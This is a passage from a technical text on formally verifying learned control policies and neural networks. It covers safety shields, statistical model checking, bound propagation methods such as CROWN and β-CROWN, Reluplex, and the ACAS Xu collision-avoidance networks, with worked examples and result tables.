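Some models compress well. Storm can represent the 22,469 states of the fruit game with a diagram of 88 nodes, and merging states that behave identically cuts their number by 95%. Other models need more drastic simplification. Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player, who collects dots in a maze. A full model of a classic maze has about 10¹² states even without the dots, and about 10⁵⁰ with them, mostly because each dot may be present or eaten. The team left the dots out because they don't affect whether a ghost catches the player. The model was still too large,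 so the team looked only ten steps ahead, computed the risk from each ghost separately, and split the work into many smaller models of around a million states each.

The table gives the share of games won during 300 training episodes, with the time one processor core needed to compute the shield.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time for the shield | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
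| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score even in the largest maze, because it often rescued the player from immediate capture. But with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep them from surrounding the player. Limiting the lookahead to ten steps made the computation possible, but it also means the guarantee covers only those steps.

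Camera images make the problem much larger. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input size for game-playing agents, has 7,056 pixels with 256 possible values each, which gives 256^7,056, or about 10^16,992, possible images. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera would record, but nobody has a list of the ones a camera would. An engineer therefore can't run the network on every input, and any proof has to involve analyzing the network's arithmetic. Researchers have extended shields to continuous and partly hidden environments, but they can't do it by listing every state.

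### What the gridworld provides for free

A gridworld is smaller than a real deployment, and its programmer also supplies four things that engineers of a deployed system have to find out or build.

**Known dynamics.** A gridworld's source code specifies its transition probabilities. But even in Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes, and the computed risks are only as accurate as those estimates. Errors also accumulate as predictions extend further ahead, which was another reason to stop at ten steps.

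**Full observation.** The delivery robot's policy receives the exact cell. If it received only a noisy or partial reading, the model would be a partially observable Markov decision process, and no algorithm can answer every verification question about such models. Tools can still compute upper and lower bounds, which are sometimes very good. In a version of the fruit game where someone secretly steals fruit before play begins, Storm finds a best winning probability of 0.660, compared with 0.666 when players can see the trees, but the computation takes significantly longer.

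A real vehicle moves continuously, not between discrete cells. Alshiekh and colleagues reduced a simulated car's position and heading to a coarse description of which side was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed. For a real car, someone would have to show that such a description covers every movement the car can make.

**A labelled hazard.** In the delivery example, the model marks which cells are water. The shielding experiments also included *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The learning agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board from the simulator's memory. The safety rules held throughout, and this required no proof that a neural network could read the oxygen gauge. A car's shield would have to get the positions of pedestrians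 from sensors, usually through another learned component that may be wrong.

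## Verifying policies when the states cannot be listed

The calculations for the delivery robot store at least one number for every state. Larger models need methods that avoid listing every state. A few of these methods keep the full guarantee, but most give up part of it or make it depend on a further assumption about the world.

### Building only the states a policy reaches

Many of the states in a model are unreachable under a fixed policy, so a verifier can leave them out. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects the model checker Storm to trained neural networks. Given a Markov decision process and a policy, Storm runs the network on each new state while building the model, and adds only the states that the chosen action can lead to. The tool then computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. The result is as strong as in a gridworld, because the policy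 can never reach the omitted states.

A later study, *COOL-MC* (2026), uses the tool on a policy for maintaining a network of bridges and computes a 3.55% probability of bridge failure. It also proposes debugging policies from large or continuous environments on a smaller, discrete model that captures the environment's "essential structure". This is a sensible way to find faults, but a low failure probability in the small model does not bound the failure probability in the large environment. Unlike an abstraction, the small model need not cover every behaviour possible in the large environment, so a safety claim would rest on an engineer's judgement of what is essential.

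The reachable states can also be too numerous to list. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) fully checks a small hospital model, but warns that exhaustive analysis becomes intractable in larger environments. Compact symbolic models, like the 88-node diagram of the fruit game, also keep the full guarantee, but a neural network's choices may lack the patterns needed to keep such a diagram small.

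### Merging states into regions

A verifier can instead group states into regions and treat each region as one state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for networks that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. Starting from a region of initial states, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest probability of each action across the region and computes the region each action leads to. Repeating this for k rounds produces an interval Markov decision process, in which some probabilities are ranges. A model checker can then compute the worst case over those ranges.

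Suppose that a robot's network takes a shortcut with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on where in the region the robot is. The shortcut fails 5% of the time and the alternative 1%. The probability of failure is then at most 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.034. If the limit is 0.03, this bound is too high to prove that the robot meets it, but the robot may still do so, because it may never occupy the worst position. Splitting the region may show that the robot enters only the part where the network takes the shortcut with a probability of at most 0.4. The bound then falls to 0.026, which proves that the robot meets the limit.

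Spurious counterexamples can guide how merged states are split. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies the same kind of refinement to merged neurons. Refinement may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

Yes-or-no statements about the state, such as "the battery is above 20%", can also define regions. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), Vinzent and colleagues compute which combinations of such statements a policy can reach and check that none of them is unsafe. Their method applies more widely than listing every state, but a person has to supply the statements and a formal model of the environment. With either kind of region, the safety claim depends on that model allowing everything the real environment can do.

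### Proving a long task in pieces

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, split one task into several and verified each separately. Their simulated agent must cross a floor of nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every step. An existing method couldn't prove any probability of success for the whole trip. So they trained networks for shorter trips between rooms and gave each network a certificate, which is a function whose existence implies a minimum probability of success.

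Three of these trips lead from the start to the goal, with proven success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying them gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole task. The agent probably does much better, since none of the trajectories that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the combined policy hits a wall. But the guarantee shrinks with every added trip, and ten trips proved at 90% each would give only about 35%.

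The multiplication is valid only if each trip ends inside the starting region covered by the next trip's proof. The certificates also depend on knowing how the agent moves and how the noise is distributed.

### Separate shields for a team

A single shield for a whole team has to cover every combination of the members' states. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute one for three cars driving in a line, where each gap had to stay between 0 and 200 metres. They stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the computation done. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields for the cars took three seconds.

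Each car's separate shield has to rely on the car behind, because no car can prevent another from running into its rear. In this model a collision stops both cars, and neither can then keep the required distance from the car ahead. Brorholt and colleagues therefore computed each shield on the assumption that the car behind will not cause a collision, which that car's own shield ensures. They worked from the back of the line forwards, so no two shields relied on each other. Computing a shield with the full 200-metre limit took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

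The shielded cars had a higher total following cost than the best policy trained without a shield (26,435 compared with 16,854) because they kept larger gaps. The unshielded policy drove very close to the car ahead and risked a crash.

Some teams need promises in both directions. Suppose two robots each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. Without information about the other robot, a shield must always make its own robot choose 0. If the second robot promises to choose 0, the first can safely choose either. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, check a set of such promises together, so the robots can rely on each other without making the proof circular. In one of their six environments, two robots stand on plates to hold doors open while a third goes through. Ordinary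 separate shields keep the third robot away from the doors because its teammates might step off the plates.

In the largest environments, Adalat and colleagues searched up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified up to 390. The agents then learned which certified set gave the most reward. Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents earned more reward with the new ones, and their reward approached that of agents under a joint shield.

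These proofs hold only if every teammate runs its own shield and the model of everyone else is accurate. In the line of cars, no shield controls the front car. Its speed in the model changes by at most 2 metres per second each second, but a real car can brake several times harder.

### Looking a few steps ahead

An engineer can also avoid building the whole model by examining only the near future while the system runs. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling describe one version in their survey of earlier work. The program simulates the learned policy's next step and carries it out only if a backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, it switches to the backup. This method requires an environment predictable enough for one simulation to show what will happen. Other versions check every possible outcome over the next k steps and, like the Pac-Man shield, guarantee nothing beyond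 them.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the lookahead matters, although it computes shields between training episodes, not during operation. The shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the lookahead period at 5% or less. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

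In their crossroads environment, which has 202 states, the agent chooses between a safe road and a dangerous but more rewarding one, then follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity environment, which has 2,000 states, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes and the average reward after training, over 100 repetitions.

| Steps ahead | Crossroads: unsafe | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe | Gravity: reward |
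|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, looking 25 or 75 steps ahead was no better than looking 6, so an engineer who tried all three might reasonably have concluded that the lookahead was long enough. Near the gravity well, longer lookahead steadily reduced the danger but eliminated nearly all the reward. Any claim that such a shield is safe depends on the assumption that no unavoidable danger lies beyond the last step it examines.

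### Counting successful runs

Statistical model checking does without a list of states altogether. An engineer runs a fixed policy n times, usually in a simulator, and records the share of runs p̂ that meet the requirement. If p is the true probability, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

To keep that chance at or below δ, the engineer needs

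n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.689. Dividing by 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. If the delivery robot succeeds in at least 99% of them, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that it meets its 0.98 requirement.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so 18,445 runs are enough for a tiny grid or for the full game of Pac-Man. Reducing the error to 0.001, however, requires about 1.84 million runs. The formula also requires more runs than necessary when failures are very rare. After 18,445 runs without a failure, it bounds the failure rate at 1 in 100, whereas the zero-failure calculation used for the reactor software bounds it at about 1 in 6,000.

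A retrained policy needs a new set of runs. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the method usually works only for requirements that can be checked in a run of limited length. No number of ten-minute runs can establish that a robot stays safe forever. Like the reactor tests, the method also depends on independent runs and a realistic mix of situations.

### Shields from learned probabilities

Hoeffding's inequality can also bound the probability of a single move. In the study with the crossroads and the gravity well, the agent knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are. It counts the outcomes of each action, and one of the estimation methods uses these counts to put an interval around each probability. The interval's half-width is √(ln(2/δ′)/(2N)), where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state and δ′ is the allowed chance that the interval misses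 the true probability. Splitting a total allowed error of 0.1 evenly across 1,000 unknown probabilities gives a δ′ of 0.0001. Narrowing one interval to ±0.01 then takes about 49,500 tries of that action in that state.

A cautious shield assumes the worst value in each interval. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, it blocks the action. The agent then never tries the action, so the interval never narrows, even if the true risk is below the limit. Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent take a random action in 5% of training steps, even if the shield would block it. This makes training somewhat less safe.

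The default method uses narrower intervals that carry no statistical guarantee. Near the gravity well, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe without a shield, and the average reward was 30.35. A shield computed from the true probabilities cut unsafe episodes to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. With the learned shield, 4.0% of episodes were unsafe, but the reward was only 8.27. In a simulated aircraft encounter with 1,665 states, about 8% of episodes remained unsafe with the learned shield. The other aircraft moved at random, and the shield rarely had enough data to find an action that met its 5% limit.

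In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use previously collected data to compute a shield with a stated confidence. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities within the learned ranges. This seems to conflict with the two-room example, where no shield could stop all unsafe policies without also blocking a safe one.

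Their agent, by contrast, must specify in advance how it will divide its permitted risk. It can assign a risk of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, because the average of 0.5 is within the limit, but it can't assign 1 to both. This gives the shield the agent's plan for the room it didn't enter, which the earlier shield lacked.

The safety guarantee of a learned shield depends on its data. If engineers collected all of the data on dry roads, the intervals may be narrow and still exclude the true probability of skidding on ice. A map that omits possible moves is worse, because the shield treats those moves as impossible, and more data about the moves on the map will not correct that.

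### Continuous states and partial views

To shield a system with continuous states, engineers usually divide the range of each variable into intervals and apply the method for finite models to the resulting cells. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) trains a flight policy this way, with finite sets of abstract states and actions. The proof then depends on calculating every cell that the real system could enter next from each cell under each action. If the calculation misses one, the shield may allow a fatal action. State explosion also returns, because every added variable multiplies the number of cells.

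Partial observation makes a shield more cautious. In Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling's method for teams, an observation counts as safe only if every full state that could produce it is safe. A car that can see 40 metres in fog would have to drive as if something might be standing at 41 metres. The method is sound as long as the sensors never rule out the true state, an assumption that fails when a camera system misses a pedestrian.

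### Trained policies on a real robot

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, dealt with both problems by proving much narrower properties. They trained policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. Its nine inputs were seven laser distance readings and the direction and distance of the target, and its three possible actions were to move forward, turn left or turn right.

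Amir and colleagues kept 780 policies that had reached the target in at least 96% of training runs, and checked six properties of each. Three concerned collisions. For example, if the front laser detects a nearby obstacle and the robot is free to turn, the policy must not choose to move forward. The other three ruled out endless turning on the spot. To analyse several turns in a row, they set the angle between neighbouring lasers equal to the robot's turning angle, 30 degrees. After each turn, six of the seven readings shift along by one place, so the verifier can compute those six without a map.

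This produced 4,680 queries for a network verifier. Collision queries usually took seconds, while queries about a full circle of 12 turns usually took hours, and 9.6% of all queries reached the 12-hour limit. The verifier found that 752 policies could cause a collision and 778 broke at least one of the six properties; only two passed all six. A faster method, which searches for bad inputs by following the network's gradients, found 1,421 of the collision faults, compared with 2,126 for the verifier.

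Amir and colleagues then ran policies on the physical robot and confirmed that the ones the verifier had flagged were flawed. The 778 flagged policies would not necessarily crash the robot often. All of them had done well in training, and a policy fails the check if it makes a bad choice on any reading in the specified range, however rarely that reading occurs.

For the two that passed, the proof rules out only certain collisions on the next step and certain endless turns. It doesn't show that the robot will ever reach its target. One of them needed to be twice as far from an obstacle as the other before it would move towards it, and such caution can keep a robot from reaching a target close to an obstacle. The proof also assumes that the seven lasers detect any obstacle, but at a distance of one metre, neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart, so a chair leg can stand between them.

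Later work on the same kind of navigation has kept to narrow properties. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it can't guarantee the robot's absolute safety, because the task is complex and the robot has so much freedom, and instead uses constraints on obstacles in particular directions. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), extends the approach to steering an instrument during a colonoscopy. Marzari, who also worked on the Turtlebot study, has the training program collect safety properties automatically from small areas around the unsafe states that the agent encounters. This saves people from writing each property by hand, but a kind of accident that never happens in training produces no property to check.

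## How a property of a neural network is proved

In each query, Amir and colleagues give their network verifier a network f, a set X of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to show that no input in X produces a forbidden output. For a robustness property, X contains every image within a stated distance of a given image, and an output is forbidden if some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

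Many verifiers treat this as a minimisation problem. They write the property as g(x) > 0, where g might be the right class's score minus a wrong class's score. If the smallest value of g over X is positive, the property holds. Finding the exact minimum can take far too long, so a verifier often computes a lower bound on it. A positive lower bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

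A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods differ:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Suppose y must stay below 2.5. The numbers that enter the two units are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

### Why the search is hard

As in Bollig's three-unit network, each on-off pattern of the units gives a linear formula.

| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Largest value |
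|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, so the requirement holds. Linear programming, a standard way to optimise a linear formula under linear constraints, can quickly find the maximum for any one pattern. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a question about a network. The puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names three variables or their opposites, and the solver has to make at least one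 of the three true in every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add up the results, so its output reaches n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

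The theorem concerns the worst case, so a network trained to steer an aircraft may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle. The construction is also useful for testing verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of 100 networks made this way, half from solvable puzzles and half from unsolvable ones. The right answers are known in advance, so a wrong verdict exposes a bug in the verifier.

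### Solving the constraints directly

One approach gives the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, with each ReLU written as a choice between two cases, but the solver may then have to check the combinations one by one. Reluplex, the algorithm in Katz and colleagues' paper, delays these choices as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Each ReLU unit gets two variables, z for its input and h for its output. The linear equations between units always hold, but h may temporarily differ from ReLU(z), and the algorithm repairs these mismatches as it runs.

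Suppose the question is whether y can reach 1.5 in the two-unit network. A run might start with every variable at 0 and raise y to 1.5. Since y = h₁ + h₂, the algorithm also raises h₁ to 1.5. Now h₁ doesn't match z₁, which is still 0, so the algorithm raises z₁ to 1.5 by setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. That makes z₂ = 0.5, so the algorithm sets h₂ to 0.5 to match. The run ends with the input (1, 0.5), whose output is 2, and the algorithm didn't have to guess which units were on.

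If the question is whether y can reach 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed. After a set number of repairs to the same unit (five in the experiments), Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and continues with each. If every case ends in a contradiction, y cannot reach 2.5.

During the search, the algorithm also tightens the limits on each variable. If these limits show that a unit's input can't be negative, the algorithm treats the unit as on and never splits it. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after the algorithm split about 10% of the units, it didn't need to split the rest.

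Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about 300-unit networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best of the five, Gurobi, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. They expected the same approach to work for other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several units, and their later tool, Marabou, supports these. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

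Gurobi used a different encoding, mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch s, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If M is at least as large as z can ever be in either direction, four constraints describe h = ReLU(z) exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ M·s, h ≤ z + M·(1 − s).

The constraints force h to equal z when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. A solver typically begins by letting s take fractional values, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve, and then branches on the switches whose values in the solution are fractional.

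The bound from the fractional problem depends heavily on M. In the two-unit network, M = 2 is large enough and gives y ≤ 3, while M = 1,000 gives y ≤ 1,001. Tight limits on each unit's input allow a smaller M, which leaves the solver much less branching to do, and some methods compute such limits quickly.

### Bounding all the inputs at once

Bound propagation computes limits for the whole input set, layer by layer, with no search. The simplest version keeps one interval for each unit. If z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the largest possible z is

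b + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over the positive weights) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over the negative weights).

Swapping l and u gives the smallest. The ReLU then raises any negative limit to 0.

In the two-unit network, z₁ and z₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and y ≤ 4. This bound is too weak to prove that y stays below 2.5. The units can't both output 2 at once, because the first does so only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't include the fact that both units share the same x₂. In a deep network these errors can build up, because each layer's overly wide intervals become the next layer's inputs.

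Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keep track of shared inputs with a method called CROWN. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. A unit that is on for the whole input set, or off for all of it, is already linear and needs no enclosing. For an unstable unit, whose input z can range from a negative l to a positive u, the lines are

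αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is z/2 + 1, so

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This bound of 3 is tighter than the interval bound because x₂ cancels. The mixed-integer solver gets the same bound with M = 2 when it lets the switches take fractional values.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, choosing the upper or lower line for each unit according to the sign of its weight. This leaves a linear formula in the previous layer's values, and CROWN repeats the step until the formula contains only the network's inputs. If every input lies within ε of a given point x⁰, the largest value of this final formula, w·x + c, is w·x⁰ + ε Σ|wᵢ| + c.

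CROWN's running time grows in proportion to m²n³ for a network with m layers of n units, whereas that of exact solvers can grow exponentially. Zhang and colleagues used it to compute bounds for networks of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex, which gives exact answers, could take hours on 300 units. CROWN is faster but may fail to prove a property that is true.

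For large networks, the bounds were often very small. One network had seven layers of 1,024 units and classified CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs in ten categories. On average, CROWN could rule out a switch to a randomly chosen wrong category only for changes of up to 0.00169 in each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The largest safe change may be bigger, since CROWN gives only a lower bound on it.

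The slope α of the lower line is a free choice. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. This rule can give a loose bound for the network as a whole. In the example, it sets α = 1 for both units, so the lower bound on the output is y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. Plain intervals give the tighter bound y ≥ 0, as does setting both slopes to 0.

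A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, making repeated small changes that raise the lower bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) credits it to earlier work by Xu and colleagues. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a search that stops early or gets stuck may leave the bound weak, but it won't make the verifier accept a false property. In the example, α-CROWN can't improve the upper bound of 3, because that bound uses only the upper lines.

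### Splitting the cases that remain

Branch and bound combines bounds that are quick to compute with the case splits of an exact solver. The verifier bounds the whole problem first. If the bound doesn't settle whether the property holds, the verifier picks an unstable unit, divides the inputs into those that turn it on and those that turn it off, and bounds each part separately. It splits again only where the new bound is still too weak.

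The whole proof for the two-unit network fits in a few lines:

- If z₁ < 0, the first unit outputs 0, so y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, which is too weak, so the verifier splits the second unit as well.
  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ < 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The three finished cases cover every input and prove that y ≤ 2. This bound is exact because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. The verifier did not need to split the second unit when the first was off, so it skipped one of the four on/off patterns. In a large network, the same kind of skipping can remove most of the search.

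The order of the splits affects how many the verifier needs. Wang and colleagues describe a common rule that estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound, and a newer rule that runs bound propagation on the best few candidates before choosing one.

Each split also adds a fact about the inputs. When the first unit is on, for example, x₁ + x₂ can't be negative. Linear programming solvers can use such facts, but they are slow and hard to run on graphics processors, the chips that make bound propagation fast. CROWN replaces the split ReLU with a straight line but otherwise ignores the added fact. β-CROWN, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses the fact when computing the bound.

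Take the case where both units are on, so that y = 2x₁, and look for a lower bound. Over all inputs between −1 and 1, 2x₁ can be as low as −2. But z₁ and z₂ are not negative in this case, so subtracting multiples of them can only make the value smaller:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂), for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the right-hand side is 0 for all inputs, so y ≥ 0. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient ascent. As with α, every permitted value gives a valid bound.

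The same step can expose cases that no input satisfies. Suppose the network had a third unit with input −x₁ − 0.1. Adding half of z₁ and half of z₂ to that input always gives −0.1, so the third unit must be off whenever the first two are on, and the verifier can discard the case in which all three are on. A verifier whose bound propagation ignored the splits would miss many such cases and keep splitting them. It could even split every unit and still have no answer, so it would no longer be complete.

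On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programming solvers. If the user stops it early, it still returns a valid bound, though a weaker one. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques, and for smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming with limits from α-CROWN in place of a loosely chosen M. A later addition uses the constraints from each split to exclude inputs that are already settled. This more than halved the running time on one set of control problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

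### Turn advice for aircraft

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex for a real application, ACAS Xu, which is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

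The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The engineers limited the time to nine values, and the previous advice has five, so they trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores five options: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system advises the option with the lowest score.

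Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so these tests did not cover every input. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each on one or more of the networks. The times in the table are totals for the queries that finished.

| Property | Proved | Violated | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
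| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
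| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

All the networks are the same size, but some queries are much harder than others, partly because they cover larger sets of inputs. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and directions within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, whereas Property 7 covers distances from zero to 60,760 feet and every direction and heading. The robustness queries also took longer when they covered more inputs. For one input point, proving that the advice stayed the same took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each input,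 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

The violations also needed interpretation. The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real fault, which simulations had also revealed, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than necessary.

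ACAS Xu became a standard test for verifiers. In their work on Marabou, Katz and colleagues checked the first four properties on all 45 networks. The other six properties add one query each, for a total of 186. Ladner and colleagues report that the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and that some queries never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 queries, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished, with a time limit of 116 seconds per query. They produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since all three verifiers ran on machines with graphics processors.

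A deliberately simple program in the same test shows how much of the progress depends on branching. It searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs.

None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft avoid each other. Property 3 rules out the advice "clear" when an intruder is approaching head-on, but it would still hold if the network advised a turn in the wrong direction. Proving that the advice prevents collisions also requires a model of how both aircraft move.

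### Training networks to be verifiable

The difficulty of a proof depends partly on how many units are unstable. Suppose training had added 2 to the input of each unit in the two-unit network. Neither unit could then turn off, so y would equal 2x₁ + 4 for every allowed input, and CROWN would find the exact maximum of 6 without splitting.

Certified training pushes a network in this direction. The six networks that Ladner and colleagues describe come from a method called MTL-IBP, which minimises a mixture of two errors:

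(1 − λ) · error on an attacked image + λ · worst error that the interval bounds allow.

An attacked image is a training image with small changes chosen to cause a mistake, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Intervals give loose bounds, but they take little enough compute to be recalculated at every training step. Training can reduce the second part by making the network's intervals tighter.

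This usually lowers accuracy. A network whose units rarely switch on or off near an image is almost linear there, so it is less able to separate similar images from different categories. In the table, "proved" is the share of 10,000 test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays the same within the stated distance. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet has 200 categories, and a distance of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to two of its 255 steps.

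| Images and distance | Network | Accuracy | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
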